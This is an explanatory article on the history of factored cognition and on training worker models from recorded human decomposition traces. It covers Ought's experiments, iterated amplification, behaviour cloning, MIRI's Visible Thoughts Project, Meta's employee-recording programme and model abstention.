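# Training models to imitate human workers from recorded decomposition traces

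## Background: question trees and the idea of automating their workers

A decomposition tree consists of a question, the subquestions people split it into, any further subquestions below those, and all the answers. A separate person, called a worker, handles each question and sees only that question, any material that came with it, and the answers to any subquestions they choose to ask. Around 2018, a few AI researchers proposed using these trees as training data. They would record what each worker did, train a model to do the same thing in the same situation, and have the model take over the workers' jobs.

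Much of this work took place at Ought, a non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Open Philanthropy quoted that mission when it recommended a $525,000 grant. Ought called its project factored cognition. Paul Christiano, a member of Ought's board, proposed iterated amplification, a training method that relies on the same kind of tree. He formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ought has been largely dormant since it announced that most of its staff had moved to Elicit, a company it had spun off (Ought, 2023). Stuhlmüller is Elicit's chief executive, according to *Andreas Stuhlmüller* (Foresight Institute).

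### One question, seven workers

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows a worker's first steps in answering the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?" and gives the volume of a dime as 0.34 cubic centimetres. A complete tree might look like the one below, where the other figures are rough guesses for illustration.

| Worker | Question the worker sees | Subquestions the worker asks | Reply |
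|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub? | Those of workers 2, 3 and 4 | About 490,000 |
| 2 | What is the volume of a US dime? | None | 0.34 cubic centimetres |
| 3 | What is the volume of an ordinary bathtub? | Those of workers 5, 6 and 7 | 280,000 cubic centimetres |
| 4 | What share of a container do loosely poured coins fill? | None | About 60% |
| 5 | How long is an ordinary bathtub on the inside? | None | 140 centimetres |
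| 6 | How wide is an ordinary bathtub on the inside? | None | 50 centimetres |
| 7 | How deep is an ordinary bathtub on the inside? | None | 40 centimetres |

Worker 7 estimates a depth without knowing that the estimate will be used to count coins. Worker 1 only has to multiply 280,000 by 0.6 and divide by 0.34, and never learns how long the bathtub is.

Each worker does this in their own workspace, a page that holds the question, the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and room for a reply. The context is the exact contents of the workspace when a worker acts, and an action is a single move, such as asking a subquestion or replying. Worker 1 takes four actions in four different contexts, since the workspace changes each time an answer comes back. Worker 3 also takes four actions and the others take one each, for a total of thirteen.

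### Why anyone would divide a question like this

One person with a search engine could answer the question about dimes in ten minutes, but the method is meant for questions that no single worker could answer. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* gives the example of how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good, and assumes that each worker has 15 minutes and never returns. Nobody can learn enough about charity, finance and forecasting in that time. But a worker can read three sentences and judge whether the first two imply the third, or look at the first step of a plan and think of one way it could go wrong. The hope is that enough small contributions, properly combined, can answer the large question.

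*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced iterated amplification, gives a more detailed example in which a city has to choose between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained on human judgments would reproduce their errors, which may be large, and training one on how transit systems actually turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new data point. Instead, a person splits the comparison into usefulness, total cost and possible risks. They then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and construction cost into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that this approach works only if people can identify the parts of a task and do the smallest parts themselves. In its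 example of defending a computer network, one of the smallest parts is judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

How far this goes is an open question. Ought asked whether people could solve any cognitive problem to any standard through short, nearly context-free tasks, and thought it reasonable to expect that they could not. If they could, no cognitive problem would require years of learning. Stuhlmüller raised the same difficulty in a May 2018 talk on factored cognition, using the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has built up concepts and habits that make the problem manageable, whereas strangers with 15 minutes each would have to write all of that down for one another.

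The other reason to build a tree is that people can inspect it. If worker 1 had forgotten about the air between the coins, the answer would have been about 820,000, and anyone who read the tree could have seen which subquestion was missing. Stuhlmüller based the talk's case for safety mainly on this. Developers usually train AI systems on whether they succeed at a task, and the reasoning behind the success is hidden. If a system takes only steps that people endorse, any bad result has to come from a series of such steps. Stuhlmüller called this a much better starting point than the usual one, though far from a guarantee.

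The reservation is serious because a tree can go wrong as a whole even when every worker acts sensibly on what they can see. As Ought pointed out, no one sees the big picture. The chance that at least one worker makes a mistake also rises with the number of workers. If each worker errs independently one time in a hundred, a tree of seven workers is free of errors about 93% of the time, and a tree of a thousand almost never. As a remedy, Ought suggested letting workers call up the tree itself and ask questions about it, such as how much effort went into which part. But a large tree is too big for any one worker to read, so workers have to inspect it in small pieces too, and the inspection may fail for the same reasons as the original work.

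### Why the people have to be replaced

Ought's *Factored Cognition* begins with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that you get their answers at once. Each copy can delegate to 100 assistants of its own, and so on. If real people replaced the fast copies and everyone used their full allowance, the number of people needed to answer one question would grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. One level of assistants would take 101 people and about 25 hours of work, two levels would take 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours, and three would take just over a million people and about 250,000 hours, or 126 years of full-time work.

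Small trees also take a long time, because workers spend much of their time reading, explaining and waiting. In its early trials with volunteers, Ought (2018) found that groups took at least one to two hours to split up and answer reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. One person can answer these questions without a tree in five to ten minutes, about a twelfth of the time.

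Stuhlmüller observed in the talk that if a task needs exponentially many actions, automating 90% of them still leaves too many. In the three-level tree, about 100,000 people would remain. Even if a model could replace every worker, it would have to run a million times to answer one question, and each further level would multiply the number of runs by a hundred. Machine time is much cheaper than human time, so automation would make a few more levels affordable, but at some depth a model has to replace whole branches at once.

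### Copying the steps or copying the answers

A model can therefore learn two different things from the same tree. The bathtub tree contains thirteen pairs of a context and the action a worker took in it. A model trained on such pairs is a worker model, which takes a workspace and produces the next subquestion or the reply. Answering a new question means running it repeatedly until a new tree is complete, and people can read that tree as they could the old one. The bathtub tree also contains one pair of the top question and the final answer. A model trained on pairs of that kind takes the question about the dimes and returns a number, which is fast but leaves no steps to read.

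Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk treated recording and imitating workers' actions and training a model on only questions and answers as parts of one plan. At the end of that year, Ought reported that he had added a comment to the published talk with the changes he would now make. In the comment, he admits that the talk mixed up three related ideas. The first is a model that works in a workspace people can understand and takes steps there that an expert would approve. The second is distillation, in which a neural network learns to give directly the answers that a large tree of experts would give, without reproducing their individual steps. The third is transparency, which means checking that the distilled network behaves as the tree would have. He adds that a network could not imitate the steps of such a tree directly, because the tree would be exponentially large and nobody could write it out.

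That last remark applies to the tree as a whole. It does not rule out modelling a single worker, because there is much less to learn and people can record a modest number of examples of one worker's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues train both kinds of model side by side, one on the human's steps and one on the resulting answers.

Distillation has a counterpart, amplification, in which a person, or a model of one, answers a question by consulting several copies of the current model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Alternating the two operations avoids the exponential growth in work. In the thought experiment, a person with 100 human assistants answers many questions, and a model learns to answer as that group of 101 would. The person then works with 100 copies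 of the model. If the copies are faithful, the result has the quality of a two-level tree of 10,101 people, but it needs only one person and 100 runs of the model. Another round of training and consulting gives the equivalent of three levels for the same effort. The scheme depends on faithful copies, and Stuhlmüller said in the talk that rich subjects would need machine learning substantially better than that of May 2018, and that the approach would almost certainly fail for some of them even then.

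One reader of Stuhlmüller's comment objected that if the next model is trained only on top questions and final answers, it makes no difference to that model whether the answers came from a tree of tiny steps or from an ordinary discussion among a few experts, which would be quicker. This seems right for questions that a few experts can answer. The tree is useful for questions they cannot answer, where there would otherwise be nothing to train on. But the objection does show that a distilled model loses much of the second advantage of trees, that people can inspect them. Christiano and colleagues say that they discard the decomposition after training and that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way. They count this in favour of the method, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be far less efficient than treating it as a whole. But someone who wanted the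 tree in order to see the reasoning would need the third idea in Stuhlmüller's comment, transparency, to make up for the loss.

### Two ways to train a worker model

The simplest way to train a worker model is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that makes a model's actions match recorded human actions. The model assigns a probability p to every action that a worker might take in a given context. Training adjusts the model so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over the n recorded pairs of a context c and an action a:

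loss = −Σ log p(aᵢ | cᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the loss in this form, with "state" in place of "context". *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) minimises the same sum over every step of every recorded run. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a recorded action adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds a great deal if the model gave it a probability near zero.

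In an example from Ought, a worker who has to find 351 × 5019 asks for 300 × 5019, then for 50 × 5019, then for the sum of the two results and 5019, and replies 1,761,669. This gives four pairs of context and action. If a model gave the four recorded actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, its loss, with natural logarithms, would be 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.01, or about 1.03. Most of that comes from the first step, where a worker could just as well have begun with 351 × 5000. Probability given to an equally good step that the worker didn't take does not lower the loss. If three workers in ten do begin with 351 × 5000, the loss over many records is lowest when the model gives that step a probability of 0.3. The model therefore learns how often people take each action, with no separate measure of whether the action was a good idea. The same formula applies to distillation by supervised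 learning, with the top question in place of the context and the final answer in place of the action.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring ones more likely. It needs no demonstrations, but someone or something has to supply the scores. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that a human expert typically provides the feedback in both reinforcement learning and imitation learning, as rewards in the first and demonstrations in the second. To train a worker model, a person would write the next subquestion for the model to copy in imitation learning, or judge one the model has proposed in reinforcement learning.

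## What is recorded and how it was collected

*Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) first set out the plan to learn from people's recorded steps, starting with conversations. At the time, most conversational systems were trained on pairs of a transcript and the sentence that followed. This can be enough for booking a restaurant, but a doctor or a lawyer does a good deal of work between hearing one sentence and saying the next. They may weigh several explanations, look up a definition or do a sum, and none of this appears in the transcript. A model trained on transcripts has to infer all of this work from what the person says next.

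Stuhlmüller called his alternative DALCA, short for "dialog automation by learning cognitive actions". The system and its human helpers share a page of notes, laid out as an outline. Given the page, the system picks one action, which is to add, edit, move or delete a note, or to wait until something changes. If it adds the note "@alice What is your name?", the software sends the question to Alice and puts her answer underneath. Alice never sees most of the other notes. A training example in DALCA consists of the page and the next change to it.

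Someone who sees such a system make a mistake can correct one note without writing the whole reply, and a simple program can fill in a fact such as the user's location. The drawback was a lack of data, since researchers had collections of up to a million dialogues but no record of the steps behind them. Stuhlmüller planned to set up a market that would reward a crowd of contributors for helpful changes to the workspace. He also thought it might be enough to add workspaces to a few existing dialogues and learn from the rest as they were. If the workspace contains only the messages, DALCA reduces to the usual method, so an ordinary transcript is in effect a workspace record without the intermediate steps.

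### Contexts, actions and what happens between them

Everyone in DALCA works on one shared page, and a helper who has been there for an hour knows things that aren't on it. By May 2018, Ought had given each question its own workspace and defined more precisely what a record should contain.

The human policy H maps contexts to actions. It is stateless, so a worker's choice depends only on the context in front of them, not on anything they did or saw earlier. Choosing an action should take a few minutes at most. The transition function T is ordinary software that takes a context and an action and produces the contexts that follow. When a worker asks a subquestion, T produces two contexts: the old workspace, now waiting for an answer, and a new workspace for whoever will answer. One step turns a context c into the set of contexts T(c, H(c)), and repeating this step grows the tree. Since software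 computes T, a model only has to learn H, and the record only has to contain contexts and actions.

Suppose someone wants to know how many litres of water a family of four uses for showers in a year. This is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from guesses at its parts. A worker asks two subquestions and multiplies the answers. The trace gives five training pairs. The figures are invented.

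| Pair | Context | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many litres of water does a family of four use for showers in a year? | Ask: How many litres does one shower use? |
| 2 | How many litres does one shower use? | Reply: 60 |
| 3 | The question about the family, and the answer that one shower uses 60 litres | Ask: How many showers does a family of four take in a year? |
| 4 | How many showers does a family of four take in a year? | Reply: 1,200 |
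| 5 | The question about the family, and the answers 60 litres and 1,200 showers | Reply: 72,000 litres |

Three people produced these five pairs. Each pair is self-contained, so a developer can shuffle them with pairs from thousands of other trees.

### Why the workers are kept apart

If one person did all of this alone, they might remember while settling on 60 litres that children take shorter showers, and lower the total to 60,000 at the end. That may well be the better answer, but the context in pair 5 still contains only the numbers 60 and 1,200, so a model trained on it would be learning from what looks like a multiplication error. When the workers are separate, anyone who wants the total to allow for children has to write that down, perhaps by replying "60 for an adult, less for a child". Ought relied on short time limits and a different person for each workspace to ensure that no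 hidden knowledge built up during a task.

The guarantee covers only what workers learn during the task. The context of pair 2 does not include the figure of 60 litres. The worker supplied it from general knowledge, and a model would have to get it from somewhere else. Ought did not want to depend on such knowledge in the long run, because a system built on what its workers already know would have trouble going beyond them. The 2018 talk gave the example of judging whether two sentences contradict each other. A worker could answer directly, but only in a language they can read. The alternative was to build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all its possible pairs of phrases, using very small tasks that depend little on anyone's knowledge of the language. Stuhlmüller admitted that finding the right way to divide the problem into such tasks was much harder than answering the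 original question.

A worker can also remember thoughts from one action to the next in the same workspace. Whoever wrote the first subquestion about showers probably meant to multiply, but pair 3 does not include that intention. Ought came across this problem in its taxonomy when considering how to time workers. If a worker's 15 minutes keep running while they wait for answers, the whole tree has to finish in 15 minutes, but if the clock stops, they get extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the workspace to a new person after each answer, with notes on the page to make up for losing what the previous person had in mind. Pairs 1, 3 and 5 would then come from three different people. This works less well if workers can overwrite the page, as they could in DALCA, because a new person sees only the latest version, while someone who had stayed would remember the earlier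 ones.

### Pointers and budgets

A context has to be small enough to read in a few minutes, so Ought used pointers, which are short labels that stand for something larger, to let workers answer questions about texts as long as a book. A worker who is asked why the protagonist crashed the car in #1 can open #1 to read the first few sentences and find another pointer to the rest, or can pass #1 to someone else without opening it. The trace records each opening as an action, so it shows which passages a worker had read before each step. Many workers would never need to know what the pointers stood for. For example, their whole job might be to ask the same question about every item in a list.

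Each workspace has a budget, which keeps the tree of subquestions from growing forever. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the budget it may use, and gets back whatever is left along with the answer. The recorded context has to include the budget, because a worker with a minute left will guess at an answer when a worker with an hour would ask a subquestion. Without it, the training data would show workers acting differently in what looked like the same situation.

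### Reasoning that people would endorse

Ought wanted to record steps of reasoning that people would endorse after thinking them over, rather than an accurate picture of how people think in everyday life. Breaking thought into small written steps changes it in any case. Ought hoped to collect reasoning that people consider helpful and cautious, including formal tools such as probability theory and rougher checks that are useful only in some situations.

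Behaviour cloning copies poor steps as well as good ones, so someone has to decide in advance how the workers should reason. The workers then have to reason that way while they are being recorded, which is demanding. The designers could remove poor steps afterwards, but only if they could recognise them.

### Mosaic: question trees built by volunteers

Ought ran its experiments with people in two web apps, Mosaic and Relay, and used separate command-line programs, Patchwork and Affable, for automation. Mosaic gave participants one workspace at a time and turned any text in square brackets into a pointer. A scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace and made sure subquestions were finished before the questions above them. Ought had originally planned for a human manager to do the scheduling, but this proved harder than expected.

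Over two months in late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions. The 7 to 10 participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI) and similar organisations. All but one session used SAT reading questions, and all but the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. The participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. At 90 seconds each, 50 hours is enough for only 2,000 turns in a workspace, so the collection was small.

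The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought blamed the one-hour sessions, and was confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting the amount of text, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. This change would probably also have improved the records, because a model trained on rushed work learns to imitate it.

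Some of Ought's other changes made sense for the experiments but would have made the records worse as training data. For example, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no limits, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. This saved a great deal of time, but an oracle's answer draws on knowledge that is not in the context, so it breaks the rule that isolation was meant to enforce.

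Early on, Ought had also asked participants to observe limits, such as not opening too many pointers, but it later let them do anything the app allowed. Participants proposed their own norms, such as whether to use up a time budget or return part of it, but did not yet follow them consistently. This approach is a reasonable way to test whether a group can solve a problem in pieces, but it does not produce a record of reasoning that everyone involved would endorse.

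### Relay: ten minutes each, one after another

Participants in Relay worked in sequence rather than in a tree. Each spent 10 minutes on a problem, left notes for the next person and did not come back to it. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming, and participants had a shared document and a place to write code. Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, or about 47 hours of work. Participants solved four of the problems.

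It is unclear how much of this was due to splitting up the work. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles on their own either. Most were strangers, so they couldn't be sure that the code they inherited was correct, and sometimes it wasn't. They also needed several attempts to learn that the best use of 10 minutes was often to tidy up the notes or write a test, and leave further progress to someone else. The records have a further weakness as training data for a worker model, because 10 minutes of reading, thinking and coding involves many steps, and the notes at the end record only the result.

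### What the sessions were for

Ought described both sets of experiments as exploratory, aimed at learning how to test whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces. It did not yet regard the resulting trees as representative of the data it would want for machine learning. That data would need much finer steps, closer to an algorithm for working with concepts than to a group of people discussing a reading passage. Ought's December 2018 update linked to an example workspace and to five trees from the second session, and mentioned similar data from the other six. The five trees show what a trace looked like but are far too few to train on.

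By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week, about three times as much as in all seven Mosaic sessions together. By then, Ought had switched from splitting up the work of answering questions to splitting up the work of judging answers. In these experiments, one of two experts was supposed to mislead the judge, so some of the recorded answers were deliberately wrong, and anyone who wanted to train on them would have had to separate the roles.

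One tree from this period ran for more than two months without reaching an answer. According to Ought, 22 people worked on 195 assignments in it and asked 42 subquestions. A tree like this can still supply training pairs for a worker model, because each context and action is complete even if the tree isn't. But without a final answer, it can't be used for distillation, and nobody can judge the steps by their outcome. When Ought first trained a language model on decompositions, it used a public set of questions and a small collection of its own, in a much more rigid format than anything people wrote in Mosaic.

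### Paying writers for their thoughts

In November 2021, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered to pay writers for text adventures together with the thoughts behind them. In a text adventure, a player types what their character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models could already play the dungeon master with modest success, but nobody could see how they arrived at the story. MIRI wanted to find out whether a model trained on a person's written thoughts would produce written thoughts that people could read and change.

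In one example, the player's character is at a magical academy and hears a distant shout. Before going on, the dungeon master notes that the shout came from Morven, a student and fire mage who is about to attack a zombie, and that the character's roommate knows about the fire but not the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes Morven isn't going to set the academy on fire. Other notes are about the storytelling, such as what the player is probably wondering, and some record facts that later parts of the story must not contradict.

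MIRI wanted stories, or "runs", of about 1,000 steps, each with some 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. A run would be about 300,000 words long, which MIRI estimated would take a skilled writer two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs and $1 million for a further 100, its guess at how many it would take to train a model. The plan was to train the system much like a worker model. One part would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far, and another would learn to predict the next piece of story from the same material plus that thought.

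The thoughts were supposed to help produce the story, not explain it afterwards. One writer who tried adding them to finished text found it much harder than recording real thoughts while writing. Still, a writer at step 600 may remember something from step 40 without putting it on the page, which Ought's separate workspaces were meant to prevent. MIRI's sample run had two writers, who dealt with this by taking turns, so that the same person never wrote both a thought and the passage that followed from it. If the thought left out something the passage needed, the other writer noticed immediately.

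A reader of the announcement asked how the project related to Ought's. In a question tree, workers use the answers to their subquestions, so those answers affect the result. A model trained on annotated stories might produce the thoughts and the story in unrelated ways, in which case the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it wrote the story. MIRI hoped to rule this out by changing a thought and checking that the story changed sensibly. Another reader, who worked on language models, objected to the length of the runs. Models of the time could take in about 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is only five steps. The reply was that writers find each step easier in a long story than in a short one. Ought's workers would not have had the length problem, since their contexts were short by design.

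In January 2022, MIRI accepted a first partial run of 266 steps, which earned its authors $5,320 at $20 a step. From March 2023, it halved the rate for new runs to $10 a step, or from nearly 7 cents a word to just over 3, at 300 words a step. MIRI also offered newcomers $100 for a sample of six to eight steps and another $50 for five more if it liked them. It stopped taking on writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024.

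MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) thanks the project's many contributors but doesn't give the number of completed runs. MIRI had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find somebody who could build an organisation to produce it, but got neither. It added that data it could have used in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later. One likely reason is that researchers had shown in early 2022 that large language models could be prompted to write out intermediate steps without any such dataset.

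### Recording ordinary computer work

In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots while they did their normal jobs, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation to The Verge that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote to staff that the company was working towards agents that do most of the work while people direct and review them.

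These recordings have the same form as a worker's trace, with the screen as the context and a click or keystroke as the action. They are much easier to collect in bulk. Recording a thousand people for one eight-hour day would produce 8,000 hours, about as many as Ought's participants in 2019 would have worked in a year.

Employees also act on information that is not on the screen. Someone who changes a date in a spreadsheet may be doing it because of a phone call, and the log contains the change without the call. Stuhlmüller found the same fault in transcripts. The log of an ordinary working day also includes detours, mistakes and shortcuts, so it is not a record of reasoning that people would endorse. These problems don't matter much for teaching a model to use a dropdown menu, which was one of Meta's own examples, but they matter a lot more for teaching it when to open the menu and what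 to choose.

The programme also met opposition from the employees it recorded. Bosworth had told one employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026), which cites a memo seen by the BBC, reports that by early June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition and Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta paused the programme later that month after leaving sensitive data exposed.

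In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was suspended and that the leak had exposed the collected information across the company. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings had been used to train any model. Ought's volunteers faced much less risk from a leak, because they worked on questions chosen for the experiment and a workspace held only what someone had put there for the experiment.

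At least one project has tried to add the missing thoughts to records of everyday computer use. *ThoughtTrace*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, contains 2,206 conversations between 1,058 people and 20 language models, together with 10,556 notes in which the users explained why they sent a message or what they thought of the reply. In one experiment, three leading models predicted users' next messages. With only the conversation, their predictions scored an average of 21.6 for similarity to the real messages. With the notes as well, the average rose to 30.6, and the model that gained most went from 21.3 to 35.5. Some of that gain is to be expected, since a user who has just noted that a reply was too long will probably ask for a shorter one. The notes also contain only what people thought to mention, and users could still act on things they left out.

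## Replaying recorded steps and knowing when to stop

The simplest way to automate a worker is to repeat what earlier workers did. Before showing someone a workspace, the software checks whether anyone has already acted in exactly the same context. If so, it repeats that action; otherwise, it shows the workspace to a person and stores what they do. Programmers call this caching, or memoization, and it involves no machine learning. In Ought's May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller described it as the first stage of automation. He expected it to save a lot of work wherever many contexts are simple, for instance when workers ask the same question about every item in a list.

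Ought's *Patchwork* is a command-line program that shows the user a question, a scratchpad for notes and the subquestions asked so far. The user can ask another subquestion, rewrite the scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. The program stores each context with the user's action and repeats that action automatically when the same context comes up again. This relies on Ought's assumption that a worker's choice depends only on the context.

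Real workers are less consistent than this. Stuhlmüller told his audience that he was pretending all workers were essentially identical, and that this was obviously false. In the earlier example of 351 × 5019, three workers in ten might begin with 351 × 5000. Behaviour cloning would reproduce that proportion, while a cache repeats whatever the first person did. That makes the system predictable, but it also repeats a careless step every time the same context recurs, until someone finds and deletes that step.

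### Why pointers make a cache useful

Contexts that show all their contents in full rarely repeat. A record of someone counting the items in "apples, pears, plums" doesn't help with "bread, milk". But if the list is behind a pointer and the worker acts without opening it, the action cannot have depended on what the list contains, so the software can reuse it for any list. Ought illustrates this with the task of finding the length of a list, which takes six recorded actions.

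| What the workspace shows | Recorded action |
|---|---|
| What is the length of list #1? | Ask: Is #1 empty? |
| The same, with the answer "Yes" | Reply: 0 |
| The same, with the answer "No" | Ask: What is the remainder of list #1? |
| The same, with the remainder as an unopened pointer, #2 | Ask: What is the length of list #2? |
| The same, with that length as an unopened pointer, #3 | Ask: What is 1 + #3? |
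| The same, with that sum as an unopened pointer, #4 | Reply: #4 |

Each round deals with the first item in the list and passes the remainder to the next round. A list of three items takes 17 actions and a list of a million takes about five million, but after the first few, every action repeats an earlier one. The smaller questions, such as whether a list is empty, need their own records or a piece of ordinary software.

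Sometimes a worker has to look at the items themselves. In Patchwork's demonstration, the question is whether a list is sorted. If the items are letters, a worker eventually has to open two and compare them, and the record of that step covers only those two letters. The cache would eventually cover all 676 ordered pairs of letters, but there is no such limit on pairs of sentences.

Pointers can also hide failures. Patchwork lets users pass on an answer before anyone has produced it, and its documentation warns that a worker might end up with the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Patchwork doesn't have budgets, and adding them would make many otherwise identical contexts look different, because one workspace might have 900 seconds left and another 890. Ought considered rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, or hiding it behind a pointer. However, a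 budget that shrinks with every subquestion would end the loops that a cache can create. If a recorded step leads back to its own context, the software can repeat the same question forever, so Patchwork needs a special check for such loops.

### Two questions that automated a programming language

Derek Elkins wrote Affable, Patchwork's successor, for Ought in late 2018. It treats people's actions as pieces of a program that they supply when the program needs them, and it can export the stored actions as fairly readable Haskell code. Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. An expression in it is a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another.

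He worked through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two small expressions, following a standard step-by-step procedure called the CEK machine. The first, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies a function that returns its input unchanged to another such function. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), applies a function that returns the first of its two inputs. Ought reported that Affable could then evaluate every other expression without human help, including exponentiation with numbers written as functions, and expressions whose evaluation never ends. Elkins confirmed this by reading the exported code.

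Two examples were enough because the procedure has few cases. The next step depends on which of the three kinds of expression has come up and on what is waiting for the result. Everything else, however large, can stay behind pointers. Since the lambda calculus can express any computation, the test showed that a finite number of human actions can automate any procedure that people already know how to spell out. Stuhlmüller had said in the talk that if question trees failed on some problem, it would be because short tasks could not produce the right program, not because the trees could not run it. The test does not address the difficulty of finding the program, because Elkins knew the procedure before he started.

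Ordinary questions don't fall into a short list of cases. "How many litres does one shower use?" and "How much water does a shower take?" call for the same action, but a cache treats them as unrelated. The right action also tends to depend on details. Someone estimating the cost of a tunnel needs to know that it is a tunnel, and probably whether it runs under a river. Hiding those details behind pointers would make more contexts match, but the worker would lack the information needed to choose an action. Ought considered software that would learn when two questions mean the same thing. Stuhlmüller left open whether a worker's whole policy could be a lookup table, or whether much of it would require sophisticated machine learning.

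### Acting in a new context or handing it back

When a context is new, a model has to predict what a worker would do. Stuhlmüller did not expect models to manage this for every question any time soon, so he wanted them to be able to abstain and pass the workspace to a person. An unnecessary abstention wastes a few minutes of that person's time, but acting when the model should have abstained is worse, because a wrong step changes the contexts that follow and the model may then act in those too. Stuhlmüller warned that even a fairly low rate of these false positives could cascade into whole sequences of inappropriate actions.

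A model can abstain at the right moments only if its confidence is well calibrated. For example, about 99 in 100 of the actions to which it gives a probability of 99% should match what a worker would do. The developer can then set a confidence threshold below which people take over.

Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied this problem in a project called Predicting Slow Judgments. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, asked volunteers how likely statements were to be true. Some were Fermi comparisons, such as whether the weight of a blue whale in kilograms is less than 50,000. The others were claims by American politicians and journalists, rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a Fermi comparison, volunteers gave an answer within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it, and another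 180 after that. For a political claim, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could search the web. The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

The aim was to predict a person's final, slow judgment from training data that also included fast judgments, which are much cheaper to collect. Several algorithms used collaborative filtering, a technique used to recommend films, which predicts one person's rating from those of similar people. Another pooled everyone's judgments of each question and fitted a straight line to how they changed over time. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, when the training data included all the available slow judgments.

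| Method | Political claims | Fermi comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Collaborative filtering with a neural network | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Collaborative filtering with nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Collaborative filtering with singular value decomposition | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Pooled regression | 0.123 | 0.098 |

Pooled regression did best, but it cut the error of a constant guess by only about 10% on political claims. On Fermi comparisons the reduction was 29%, which lowers a typical miss from 37 percentage points to 31. When the team hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms, the lowest error on Fermi comparisons rose to 0.112. Pooled regression also ignores what a question says and who is answering it, so it cannot predict anything about a question that nobody has answered yet. A question tree needs a model for exactly those questions, since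 a cache can handle the rest.

Evans and colleagues mainly blamed their data. Extra time changed people's answers less than the team had hoped. Half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer in each task, which made it hard to tell real differences between people from noise. And with fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the language models they tried fit the training examples too closely to be useful on new ones. Two members of the team then tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as the simple models, which suggests that the algorithms had not missed obvious patterns in the data.

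Ought concluded that the project had taken a lot of work, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for relatively little scientific gain. It paused further work until it could use data from its own question trees. Evans and colleagues also suggested recording the individual steps people take as they deliberate. The published errors are averages over all the test judgments, so they don't show whether any method could have identified the judgments it could predict.

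### How errors add up

Suppose a worker model chooses an acceptable action 99 times out of 100, and its errors are independent. The chance of n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ. For 195 steps, the number of assignments in the tree from 2019 that never reached an answer, this is about 14%. With one error in a thousand steps, it would be 82%. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because a worker further up may notice that an answer looks wrong and ask again.

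Ought found in 2019 that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and it began to look into giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. If three independent voters each err 1% of the time, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. With majority voting at every step, all 195 steps succeed about 94% of the time.

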